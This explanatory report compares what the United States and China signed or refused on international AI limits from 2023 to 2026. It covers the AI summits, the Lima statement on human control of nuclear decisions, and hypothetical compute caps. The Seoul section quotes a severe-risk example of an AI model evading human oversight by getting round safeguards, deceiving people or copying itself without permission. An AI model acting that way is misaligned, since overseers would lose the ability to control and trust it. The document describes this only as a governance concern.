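# What the United States and China have said and signed on international limits to frontier AI, 2023–2026

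## What a binding limit on frontier AI would contain, and how to read official statements

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In 2026, these models write software, prove new mathematics and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some of the people who build them expect the work to lead to superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has shown that such a system exists, but the prospect has led scientists, politicians and some company heads to ask governments for an international limit. Because companies in the United States and China train most frontier models, a limit that left out either country would leave out a large share of frontier developers.

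Between 2023 and 2026, the United States and China signed some international texts on advanced AI and refused others. No treaty between them restricts how capable an AI system may become. Their statements and the texts they signed are harder to interpret than they seem, partly because the word "limit" covers very different things.

A cap limits how capable an AI system may be, or how much computing power may be used to make it. A use limit restricts what people may use AI for. For example, it could prohibit letting an AI system decide to launch a nuclear weapon. A government could comply with that rule and still train systems much larger than its current ones.

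Whether a limit is legally binding is separate from what it restricts. A state that exceeds a binding limit breaches an obligation under international law. A political commitment is a public promise by governments that creates no legal duty, so a government that drops it may lose trust but breaks no law. Arms control has examples of both. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 legally bound its parties not to use chemical weapons in war but left them free to make and store them. In 1991 George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced deep cuts in short-range nuclear weapons without a treaty, and these political commitments reduced what each side held.

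### What US officials mean by "SI"

A change in wording has also made American documents easier to misread since September 2026. On 22 September Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that US documents would now use "super" in place of "artificial". The same day, a State Department official emailed staff who handle UN affairs to tell them to make the change in all documents and positions, as *US diplomats told to say 'super intelligence'* (Boston 25 News) reported. On 29 September Trump signed an executive order extending the change to the whole executive branch. According to *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026), a State Department cable in October applied the change to emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but not to legal language or historical records.

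The order uses the new term "SI" to mean the same as "artificial intelligence" in US statute, according to the full text the Hindustan Times printed in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for the relevant chapter describe a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that humans set, which is broad enough to include a spam filter.

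Researchers have used "superintelligence" far more narrowly since the 1990s. In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ αλλάζει όνομα και στην τεχνολογία*, described an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. Spelling doesn't reliably separate the two senses. Reporter.gr also uses the one-word spelling when it reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, spoke to the UN Security Council on 23 September about "superintelligence", formerly known as AI. On the same day, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar were proposing to ban superintelligence in the older sense.

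The confusion matters most in diplomacy. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington that week, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", as The Korea Times reported in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Under the definition Trump signed a few days later, this is a dialogue about AI, and the name doesn't indicate whether it will cover superintelligence or matters such as fraud and chatbots. The definition could also change. The order gave Kratsios 60 days to propose new statutory wording, though *What's In A Name?* (2026), from the law firm Arnold & Porter, pointed out that only Congress can change the statute. Until it does, it is safest to read "SI" in an American document as "AI" unless the context rules that out.

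### Six questions, and a treaty that had answers to them

A text on AI can sound strict and oblige nobody to do anything. Six questions bring this out.

1. Whom does the text bind?
2. Does it limit development, or only use?
3. At what threshold does it apply?
4. How can the other parties check compliance?
5. What legal force does it have?
6. How does a party leave?

New START, the nuclear arms treaty that the United States and Russia signed in April 2010, settled each of these questions. It bound only those two states, so it did not cover China's arsenal. It limited how many long-range nuclear weapons each side could hold ready, regardless of how they meant to use them, which made it much closer to a cap than to a use limit. But it capped only quantity. Both sides could still replace old missiles with better ones, and the U.S. Department of State stressed at the time that the treaty did not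 cover missile defence or long-range conventional weapons.

Article II of New START, in the text the Center for Nonproliferation Studies reproduced as *New START Treaty*, set numerical thresholds for each side of 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in total. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* puts the warhead limit 74 percent below the original START treaty's 6,000. Under a fairly generous counting rule, each heavy bomber counted as one warhead toward the 1,550, however many bombs it could carry.

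To verify compliance with New START, the United States and Russia exchanged data on their nuclear forces, notified each other of changes, monitored each other by satellite, and each inspected the other's bases up to 18 times a year. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed.

New START's main text, protocol and technical annexes were all legally binding, according to NTI's *New START Treaty*. Each government also attached statements of its own views, for instance on missile defence, but the U.S. Department of Defense noted that these were not part of the treaty and bound nobody. The treaty came into force ten months after it was signed. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018) records more than 20 hearings, a Senate vote of 71 to 26 and approval by both houses of the Russian parliament, followed by the exchange of documents that brought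 the treaty into force on 5 February 2011. Both sides met the limits within the seven years allowed.

New START ran for ten years, with one possible extension of up to five. A party could also withdraw on three months' notice if it judged that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. In February 2023, Russia announced a "suspension" instead of withdrawing, although the treaty had no clause for suspension. In September 2025, with the extension running out, Russia offered to keep to the treaty's numerical limits for one more year. The United States did not reply, according to the Arms Control Association, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Even with numerical limits, inspectors and Senate approval, inspections stopped after nine years and the treaty lapsed after fifteen.

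### The same questions for an imagined cap on compute

Proposals to cap AI usually limit training compute, because it is much easier to measure than capability. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that computers do to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in a format similar to scientific notation.

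Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, while it works through text in small pieces called tokens. For every token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more when the training program works out the correction. That gives a common estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

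A US–Chinese treaty could, for example, forbid any training run above 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the level at which a 2023 US executive order, later revoked by Trump, required companies to report their runs. At the usual estimate of six FLOP per parameter per token, training a model with 2 trillion parameters on 80 trillion tokens of text would take 9.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which the treaty would allow. With 85 trillion tokens, the run would take 1.02 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the state that allowed it would be in breach. If a model uses only part of its network for each token, only the parameters in that part count.

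Such a treaty would limit the development of frontier AI, but not its use. It would bind two governments, while private companies own most of the chips. Each government would therefore need a law to hold its own companies to the cap, including in data centres they build or rent abroad.

The threshold would need a rule for which compute counts. Companies train a model in stages, first on a mass of text and then by trial and error on set tasks. If only the first stage counted, a developer could use 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP on text and as much again on the tasks, and still claim to comply. The threshold would also become less restrictive as training methods improved. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a run just under the cap would produce what had taken 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the start. A fixed compute cap therefore slows the growth of capability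 but doesn't stop it. Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, so drafters who wanted to rule it out would have to guess low or keep revising the cap.

Compute limits have some advantages for verification. Suppose a modern AI chip manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A million of them would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 29 days, while ten thousand would need almost eight years. Inspectors could therefore leave small sites alone, provided nobody was linking many of them together, and concentrate on a modest number of very large ones, which are hard to hide because they draw so much power. But satellites could not distinguish a data centre training a forbidden model from one answering customers' questions, so inspectors would need records from the chips themselves or people inside the building.

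A cap of 10²⁷ could appear in the same words in a ratified treaty or a summit communiqué, so its legal force would depend entirely on the document. Withdrawal would matter more than it did for missile treaties, because the chips would remain after the treaty ended. On the figures above, the owner of a million chips could exceed the old cap within a month.

### Who can commit each state

In the United States, the president negotiates and signs, but a treaty in the constitutional sense also needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 vote. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the November 2026 midterm elections gave Democrats a Senate majority of 56 to 44. A treaty supported by every Democrat would therefore still need 11 Republican votes.

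Presidents can also bind the country under international law through executive agreements, which don't need the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty does. Some rest on the president's own powers and others on an ordinary act of Congress, as with the 1972 agreement that froze American and Soviet missile launchers for five years. However, a statute dating from 1961 bars the executive from obliging the country to limit its armaments in a militarily significant way except by treaty or with the authority of Congress. No court has had to decide whether a data centre is an armament. An executive order instructs American agencies, promises nothing to any foreign state, and lasts until a president revokes it. Presidents can also end treaties, and George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without a Senate vote.

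In China, the top leadership of the Communist Party, under Xi Jinping, makes the main decision before any formal step. A 2023 law on foreign relations states that this leadership sets foreign policy. The Foreign Ministry handles most of the negotiating and drafting, and the State Council, the government's cabinet, concludes treaties. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which acts for the legislature between its yearly sessions, then ratifies treaties and important agreements, and can also end them. Lesser agreements need only the State Council's approval.

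The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress is very unlikely to refuse a treaty that the Party leadership wants, whereas the US Senate often leaves treaties unratified for decades. An American president's signature is therefore weaker evidence than a Chinese signature that the country will end up bound by a treaty. With China, the uncertainty comes before signing, when it can be unclear whether an official speaks for the leadership.

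### How much weight a statement can bear

Official words on AI come in many forms, and they commit governments to very different degrees. From strongest to weakest:

1. A treaty in force.
2. A joint text, which both governments have agreed word for word and published.
3. A vote at the United Nations. General Assembly resolutions only recommend, but in a recorded vote the UN publishes each state's choice. Adoption by consensus, where a text passes without a vote because no state asked for one, is weaker evidence, since a government can let a text through while disliking half of it.
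4. A readout, one government's own account of a meeting.
5. A spokesperson's answer to a question.
6. An article in state media.
7. A paper or speech from a think tank with links to the state.

Unlike a joint text, a readout gives only one government's account, so a claim that the other side accepted a limit needs confirmation in that side's own words. After the September 2026 summit, the White House reported that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but a Chinese spokesperson quoted in Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي* said only that Beijing respected the American wording.

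Leaders' off-the-cuff remarks are hard to place on the list. A president's post shows what he wants, which sometimes goes well beyond what he has signed. On 8 October Trump wrote that the White House regards anyone who still says "artificial intelligence" as the enemy, but his order, as Arnold & Porter observed, imposes no obligations on private parties and carries no penalty. When a post and a signed text disagree, the text is the better guide to what anyone must do.

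The ranking also doesn't reliably show how candid a statement is. A scholar at a Chinese state-linked institute can't commit the government to anything, so may discuss a cap on AI more frankly than the Foreign Ministry would. A paper by such a scholar is decent evidence that people near the government are considering an idea, but very little evidence that the leadership has accepted it.

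## The AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi, and the US refusal to sign in Paris

Between November 2023 and February 2026, governments held four international summits on AI, at Bletchley Park in England, then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Each produced at least one joint text, but none of the texts was a treaty. The hosts variously described countries as signing, endorsing or joining them. The table uses "joined" for all three.

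| Date | Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | joined | joined |
| November 2023 | Bletchley statement on safety testing | joined | absent |
| May 2024 | Seoul Declaration (leaders) and its annex | joined | absent |
| May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | joined | absent |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments (companies only) | nine firms at launch | one firm at launch, three by February 2025 |
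| February 2025 | Paris statement | refused | joined |
| February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | joined | joined |

The United States and China accepted the same text at only two of the summits. They warned of catastrophic harm from AI in the first text, but the second does not contain the word "risk".

### Bletchley, November 2023

The British government called the first summit on the dangers of the most capable AI models. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) lists China and the United States among the 28 countries represented, along with the European Union.

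In the declaration, the governments saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most significant capabilities of frontier models. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Besides misuse, they named "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a system might pursue something its makers didn't want and they might struggle to stop it. This risk is behind much of the worry about superintelligence, which the declaration doesn't mention.

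The governments then agreed to limited action. They would build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, support an international research network, and each develop policies at home, "collaborating as appropriate". They accepted that their approaches might differ with national circumstances and laws, and wanted regulation to be proportionate and to favour innovation. They said developers of unusually powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encouraged them to be open about how they planned to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities.

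The Bletchley Declaration differs greatly from New START on the six questions. It is a political commitment that restricts neither development nor use. Its threshold is descriptive, covering models that match or exceed "today's most advanced" ones, with no number for compute or capability. It provides for no inspections, and it has no exit clause because it creates no binding obligations to withdraw from. The closest it comes to a limit is a promise to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, which lets any government decide that no action is appropriate.

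The American and Chinese signatures at Bletchley are good evidence that both governments took the danger seriously enough to acknowledge it in writing, but very weak evidence about whether either would accept a cap on AI development. A government can believe a technology might cause a catastrophe and still want its own companies to develop it, particularly if it thinks a rival will do so regardless.

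On the second day, a smaller group discussed how governments and companies should work together on testing new models. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the group consisted of ten countries, including the United States, along with the EU and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. China had joined the general warning but was absent from this more practical work, as were Chinese companies. Their absence alone doesn't show whether Beijing declined or wasn't invited.

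### Seoul, May 2024

The second summit, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, produced separate texts for leaders, ministers and companies. News reports sometimes refer to all three as "the Seoul agreement", which makes China look more committed than it was.

The leaders met by video on the first day and issued the Seoul Declaration, in which they described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals" (Prime Minister of Canada, 2024). Its parties were the same ten countries and the EU that had signed up to safety testing at Bletchley, including the United States but not China. In an annex, the same group affirmed the importance of working together on the science of AI safety (Prime Minister of Canada, 2024). The identical membership suggests that the hosts had a standing group of partners in mind, and that China's absence may reflect who was invited more than any objection to the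 wording.

Ministers from a wider group met the next day, and their text has more to do with limits. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), 27 countries and the EU planned to identify the thresholds at which the risks of a frontier model would be "severe absent appropriate mitigations". They gave two main examples of a severe risk:

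- A model might meaningfully help a group other than a state to make or use chemical or biological weapons.
- A model might evade human oversight, by getting round its safeguards, by deceiving people, or by copying and changing itself without anyone's permission.

The second example goes further than Bletchley's brief reference to control because it describes specific, testable behaviours. The United States accepted this language, but China, which attended in person, did not. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reported that Chinese representatives took part in that day's safety discussions, but left China off the list of signatories without explaining why.

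Such a threshold is much weaker than a cap, mainly because of the words "absent appropriate mitigations". A new model that could talk a novice through making a nerve agent would probably cross the threshold, but its developer could then add filters to block questions about chemical weapons, argue that the remaining risk was acceptable, and release the model. A cap on dangerous capability would prohibit the developer from making the model at all, however good the filters were.

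The ministers also hadn't agreed on any thresholds. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France. The British press release described this more strongly, as countries "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". Both descriptions are defensible, but a reader of the press release alone would expect more than the ministers had promised.

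The companies' text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, is the only one from the four summits that includes a promise to stop developing something. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* reported that sixteen firms agreed to it at the start of the summit. Nine were American, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, and only one, the model developer Zhipu, was Chinese.

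Each company promised to publish a safety framework setting out the threshold at which it would find a risk intolerable and how it would keep its models below that threshold. It would assess risks before and during training and at release, as ITPro noted. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

This promise nominally limits development, which no government text from the summits does, but each company sets its own threshold. Home governments may have a say "as appropriate", but the company decides what counts as intolerable, whether its model has reached that point and whether its safeguards are enough. It can also rewrite the framework. Two rivals could therefore keep the same promise and have very different limits. Zeng Yi, a Chinese AI researcher quoted in the British announcement, wanted thresholds to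 be "interoperable", so that safety in one company or country would also protect the others. In the same announcement, Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the commitments but thought that regulation would obviously have to accompany them.

Two more Chinese firms, MiniMax and 01.ai, signed up in February 2025, days before the Paris summit, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025). That brought the Chinese total to three, which did not include DeepSeek or Alibaba, two of the country's most prominent developers. Zhipu and the other two signed only for themselves, so the Chinese state took on no commitment. Beijing may well have been content for them to sign, since Chinese companies seldom make international promises that their government dislikes.

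### Paris, February 2025

France and India co-chaired the third summit, on 10 and 11 February 2025. Trump had returned to office three weeks earlier, and his administration was much less interested in AI safety than Joe Biden's, which had accepted the Bletchley and Seoul texts. The hosts had also moved the focus away from safety. They called the meeting the AI Action Summit, and its *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is mostly about access to AI, jobs, energy use and the public interest.

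Frontier risk almost disappeared from the text, which contains neither the word "frontier" nor "catastrophic". The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted "the voluntary commitments launched there", and pledged to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity", such as fake videos and false news. The text omits the severe-risk thresholds that ministers had hoped to discuss by this point. A footnote limits the whole statement to civil uses of AI.

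One of the statement's six priorities was to promote "coordination in international governance", and the participants reaffirmed their commitment to start a global dialogue on AI governance and a scientific panel, both through the United Nations. But they set no rules for developers and gave nobody the power to make any.

China is on the French presidency's list of signatories, which names 57 states, counting Estonia once although it appears twice. The list also includes bodies that can't make treaties, such as the software company Hugging Face and the university Sciences Po. The United States and the United Kingdom are missing, as are four other countries from Bletchley: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. Those four absences attracted far less attention, and absence from the list doesn't prove that a government refused to sign. However, *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*,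 published by the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that several countries from the Bletchley process besides the United States and the United Kingdom had refused by the end of the day.

#### Vance's speech

JD Vance, the US vice president, addressed the summit on 11 February. He said the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", according to the Spectator's transcript, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. The Journal quoted him as saying it would "be won by building". He told the delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity, and he mocked the name of the Bletchley meeting, the AI Safety Summit.

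He argued mostly about regulation, saying that too much of it could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", as quoted in an editorial by VOA, the US government's broadcaster. He credited America's open regulatory environment with encouraging experiment and investment, and said the administration planned to keep the country's lead.

Vance came closest to addressing a cap when he argued against moves to restrict AI's development "now", a passage Reuters included among its key quotations. But his objection was general. He was mainly criticising governments that wanted heavier rules for companies, and neither the declaration nor the summit's host had proposed a treaty on superintelligence to him.

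Vance also referred to China, mostly by implication, when he warned countries against cheap technology from authoritarian states. Partnering with them, he said, would mean "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", the German broadcaster DW reported. He left after his speech and missed the closing address, in which French President Emmanuel Macron argued for less red tape but also for regulation to make AI trustworthy.

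#### The reasons each government gave

The British government gave a brief explanation for refusing to sign the Paris declaration and kept to it. Twycross (2025), a minister answering a question from the House of Lords, wrote that Britain agreed with much of the declaration but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and didn't sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Britain did sign other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

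Britain's complaint was partly that the declaration was too vague. Opponents at home wondered whether Britain was really following Washington. A spokesperson for Keir Starmer, the prime minister, said they were "not aware of the US reasons or position", according to Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration*, and a government source denied that Britain was trying to please the Americans. The denial is hard to verify because governments rarely admit to such a motive.

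The Law Gazette, an English legal magazine, reported that the United States declined to give reasons for not signing. It said the British and American refusals apparently had opposite motives, with Britain wanting something firmer and the Trump administration wanting less regulation. RUSI mentioned wide speculation that Washington disliked the language on diversity and inclusivity. That explanation is unconfirmed but plausible, because the Paris text refers to gender equality and linguistic diversity, and the administration was removing similar wording from its own policies.

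### Was it a limit that the United States refused?

The Paris declaration contained no restrictions on AI developers, so the US refusal to sign it can't have protected American developers from any. If Vance had signed, no American company would have had to cancel a training run, delay a model or let in an inspector, and no Chinese company had to do so after China signed. The text therefore doesn't support the claim, often made by commentators, that the United States refused to accept limits on AI in Paris.

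The British case also suggests that a government that wants strong international rules might refuse to sign a declaration because it is weak. The list of signatories alone is not enough to distinguish such a government from one that wants no rules.

A better argument for treating the US refusal as evidence about limits is that international rules often begin as vague declarations. Governments first agree that a problem exists, then set up a forum to discuss it, and perhaps later negotiate obligations there. A government that opposes the obligations may find it easier to stay out at the start than to resist once the forum has officials, a budget and a schedule of meetings. The Paris text endorsed UN talks on AI governance, and Trump's officials later sharply criticised those talks. Perhaps the administration refused to sign because it thought the process might lead to obligations it opposed.

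This may well be part of the explanation. It fits Vance's speech, which is much better evidence than the missing signature because he gave reasons in it. Yet it would show only opposition to a process that might one day produce a limit, and governments sometimes oppose a forum and then make a deal elsewhere. The argument is also weaker because the same administration endorsed the next summit's declaration a year later.

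China's signature calls for the same caution. It is some evidence that Beijing likes multilateral discussion of AI and the UN's role in it. But China accepted only a list of aims in Paris, so the US refusal to sign doesn't mean that China accepted limits the United States rejected. Signing required little of Beijing and gave it the chance to look cooperative when the United States declined to sign.

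### New Delhi, February 2026

The fourth summit drew 300,000 people and focused on how to spread AI's benefits, especially to poorer countries. *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), written by researchers who attended and published by the American think tank Brookings, describes it as more of a trade show than a policy conference.

The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. The official list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) includes them among 90 countries, along with the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Early reports gave lower totals, such as the 86 countries and two organisations in Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), because more countries joined afterwards. Fortune (2026) reported that the United States and China had already endorsed the text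 when it came out on Saturday 21 February, a day later than expected.

The declaration contains even less about danger than the Paris one. The words "risk", "safety" and "frontier" don't appear in it. In its passage on secure and trusted AI, the governments recognised the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures", and noted that understanding "potential security aspects" remained important. The declaration doesn't mention loss of control, the subject that had brought many of them to Bletchley.

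The New Delhi declaration also places no obligations on the countries that endorse it. The governments "take note of" a charter for wider access to AI, a collection of successful uses and a network of scientific institutions, and they "recognize" a shared library of safety tools and tests. When diplomats take note of something, they acknowledge that it exists without necessarily approving of it. Nearly every initiative is also labelled "voluntary" or "non-binding".

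#### What the US delegation said

The day before the declaration appeared, Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, gave the clearest American statement on international rules at any of the four summits. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he told delegates, "We totally reject global governance of AI," and added that the administration had said this many times. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) noted that governments were still waiting for the summit's statement when he spoke.

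Kratsios gave several reasons. He argued that AI policy should be local because it should serve the needs of particular people. He said international efforts tended either to be "purely symbolic" or to sacrifice a country's right to decide for itself. He warned that bureaucracies and central control would slow the adoption of AI, and that powers officials took in the name of safety could be used for tyranny. He also said a focus on "speculative risks" would protect established companies from competition and leave developing countries behind. He compared AI to nuclear power, which he believed could have brought abundance if fear had not held it back for decades.

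He did favour domestic rules for particular uses and industries, such as protections for children and workers, partly because people won't adopt a technology they distrust. He also wanted industry to lead the development of standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own.

Kratsios used much of the speech to pitch American chips, data centres and models to other governments, which could run them within their own borders. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, its strategy for winning the AI race, had made international partnerships one of its three pillars. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) described new programmes to support this offer, including loans, a fund at the World Bank, and volunteers to help poorer countries use AI in public services.

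#### Why sign in New Delhi and not in Paris?

That release doesn't mention the declaration or explain why the White House endorsed it. Brookings suggested that the Trump administration may be open to voluntary cooperation even though it opposes binding rules and new international bodies. That is a fair summary of its position in 2026, but it doesn't explain the change very well, because the Paris statement that the United States refused to sign in 2025 wasn't binding either.

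The Paris signatories called for coordination in international governance and backed the planned UN dialogue, which Kratsios criticised in New Delhi for its "general atmosphere of fear". They also referred to human rights, gender equality and the UN's development goals. The New Delhi Declaration includes none of this and doesn't use the word "governance". Its signatories promised to work together "while respecting national sovereignty".

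It also suited American business. The governments wanted AI to spread quickly and widely, and most countries that want advanced AI will have to buy at least some of it from American companies. The administration probably saw a declaration in favour of adoption more as promotion for American AI than as a constraint. It may also have had a diplomatic motive, since Kratsios was courting India and reminded his audience that Trump had repealed a Biden-era export rule that put India in a second tier of partners.

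The wording was largely in place before the delegates arrived. A revised draft dated 10 February, in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), is nearly identical to the final text and already contains the voluntary language and the reference to sovereignty. So the late publication doesn't seem to mean that the Americans forced a last-minute rewrite, though they could have influenced earlier drafts.

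The endorsement is consistent with Kratsios's speech, because the text imposed no obligations on the United States and he was rejecting the kind of institution that might. His speech is the stronger evidence of the US position on a cap, although it doesn't quite cover every case. "Global governance" suggests a world body with officials and central rules. A president could reject that and still negotiate a deal between two governments, like New START. But Kratsios's complaint about "speculative risks" would also apply to a two-country cap, since the cap would be meant to prevent a superintelligence that nobody has yet built.

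## The 2024 Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons, and UN votes on military AI

At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first limit on AI that the United States and China accepted directly with each other, and it covers only one use of AI. Both governments have been much warier of wider rules on military AI, and since 2025 the United States has voted against the main UN resolutions on the subject.

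### From Woodside to Lima

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, set out the US aim in a speech in June 2023. According to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*, the administration wanted a global accord under which AI programs could never authorise the use of nuclear weapons without a human in the decision loop. With a human in the loop, a system cannot proceed until a person acts.

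Biden and Xi met five months later, on 15 November 2023, in Woodside, California. Before the meeting, the South China Morning Post, citing unnamed sources, ran a headline saying that they would pledge to ban AI from autonomous weapons such as drones and from the control of nuclear warheads, according to Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*. They agreed only to hold talks. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) has one sentence on AI, in which the leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" through talks between the governments. It doesn't connect AI with nuclear weapons. The two-sentence notice from China's state news agency, Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), doesn't mention the risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, called the result modest and found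 the Chinese statement vaguer than the American one.

The two governments set up no formal talks on the nuclear question, but Biden's aides told the New York Times that Sullivan would keep discussing it with Wang Yi, China's most senior foreign policy official.

The promised AI talks took place only once under Biden, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, which also included people from the Commerce Department, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side, which included officials from the ministries for science and for industry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.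 Neither government listed anyone from its armed forces, so the talks were probably never suited to settling questions about nuclear command.

Both delegations spent part of the day on complaints, the Americans about China's misuse of AI and the Chinese about US restrictions on their AI industry. China also wanted the UN to lead on governing AI, according to the Foreign Ministry account translated by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. Both governments called the discussion constructive, but neither reported a decision. Sullivan (2026) conceded in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the talks had no significant results, but said the two sides had identified critical risks that needed more work.

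When Biden and Xi met in Lima, Donald Trump had already won the presidential election and Biden had nine weeks left in office. Sullivan told reporters there that the two countries had never made such a statement before.

### How each government worded it

Sullivan later called the result a joint statement, but the governments never published a joint text. The White House published its own account, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published two accounts the next day. The main readout was *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024). Less than four hours later, the ministry's spokesperson released *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

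| Subject | White House readout | Main Chinese readout | Chinese spokesperson's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | leaders "affirmed the need" | leaders "stressed the need" | leaders "affirmed the need" |
| Risks of AI systems | address them and improve safety | not mentioned | deal with them and make AI safer |
| Military AI | weigh the risks, and develop it in a "prudent and responsible manner" | not mentioned | weigh the risks, and take a "prudent and responsible attitude" |
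| International cooperation and "AI for good" | included | included | included |

All three English texts refer to "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Because the wording is identical, negotiators had almost certainly agreed on it beforehand. Each government also confirmed the commitment in its own account, which makes the evidence nearly as good as a joint text.

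The differences between the accounts are weak evidence of China's position. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, cited earlier reports that Washington had been pushing a reluctant China. It suggested that the Chinese readout may reflect this because the nuclear line comes last in its main body, but the line's placement alone shows little. The absence of the line on military AI from the main Chinese readout looks more significant, but the spokesperson's account included it the same day, so the omission doesn't show that Beijing rejected it.

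People have also described the commitment as broader than it was. The headline of Renshaw and Hunnicutt's Reuters report, *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*, refers to control of the weapons themselves, while the leaders mentioned only the decision to use them. In the PBS television interview *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China* (2026), Sullivan said the two countries had agreed "as a matter of policy" never to hand that decision to an AI. The leaders had only affirmed the need for human control over the decision, without promising to maintain it.

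### What the sentence leaves open

The Lima statement covers two of the nine nuclear-armed states and leaves out Russia, which has the most warheads. It limits only the use of AI and sets no threshold, so in principle it applies to any AI system, however simple. Neither side can check whether the other complies. The statement is a political commitment with no exit clause, so a government could abandon it without telling anyone. When reporters in Lima asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry it out, he replied, "No, obviously not" (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

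The Lima sentence also clearly covers only one step in a nuclear launch, the leader's choice of response. Before that choice, satellites and radars look for incoming missiles, and software separates real launches from noise. Officers then judge whether an attack is under way and give the leader a list of possible responses. After the choice, crews carry out the order. Both governments remain free to use AI for early warning, picking targets and drawing up the list of responses.

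A leader who depends on a machine's summary may control very little. Suppose an AI system reports with 97 percent confidence that 200 missiles will land in twelve minutes, and indicates that one of three responses would limit the damage. The president would still decide, which satisfies the Lima sentence, but nobody would have time to find out where the 97 percent came from. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because five seemed too few for a real attack. The Lima sentence doesn't require either country to have a person assess warnings as Petrov did.

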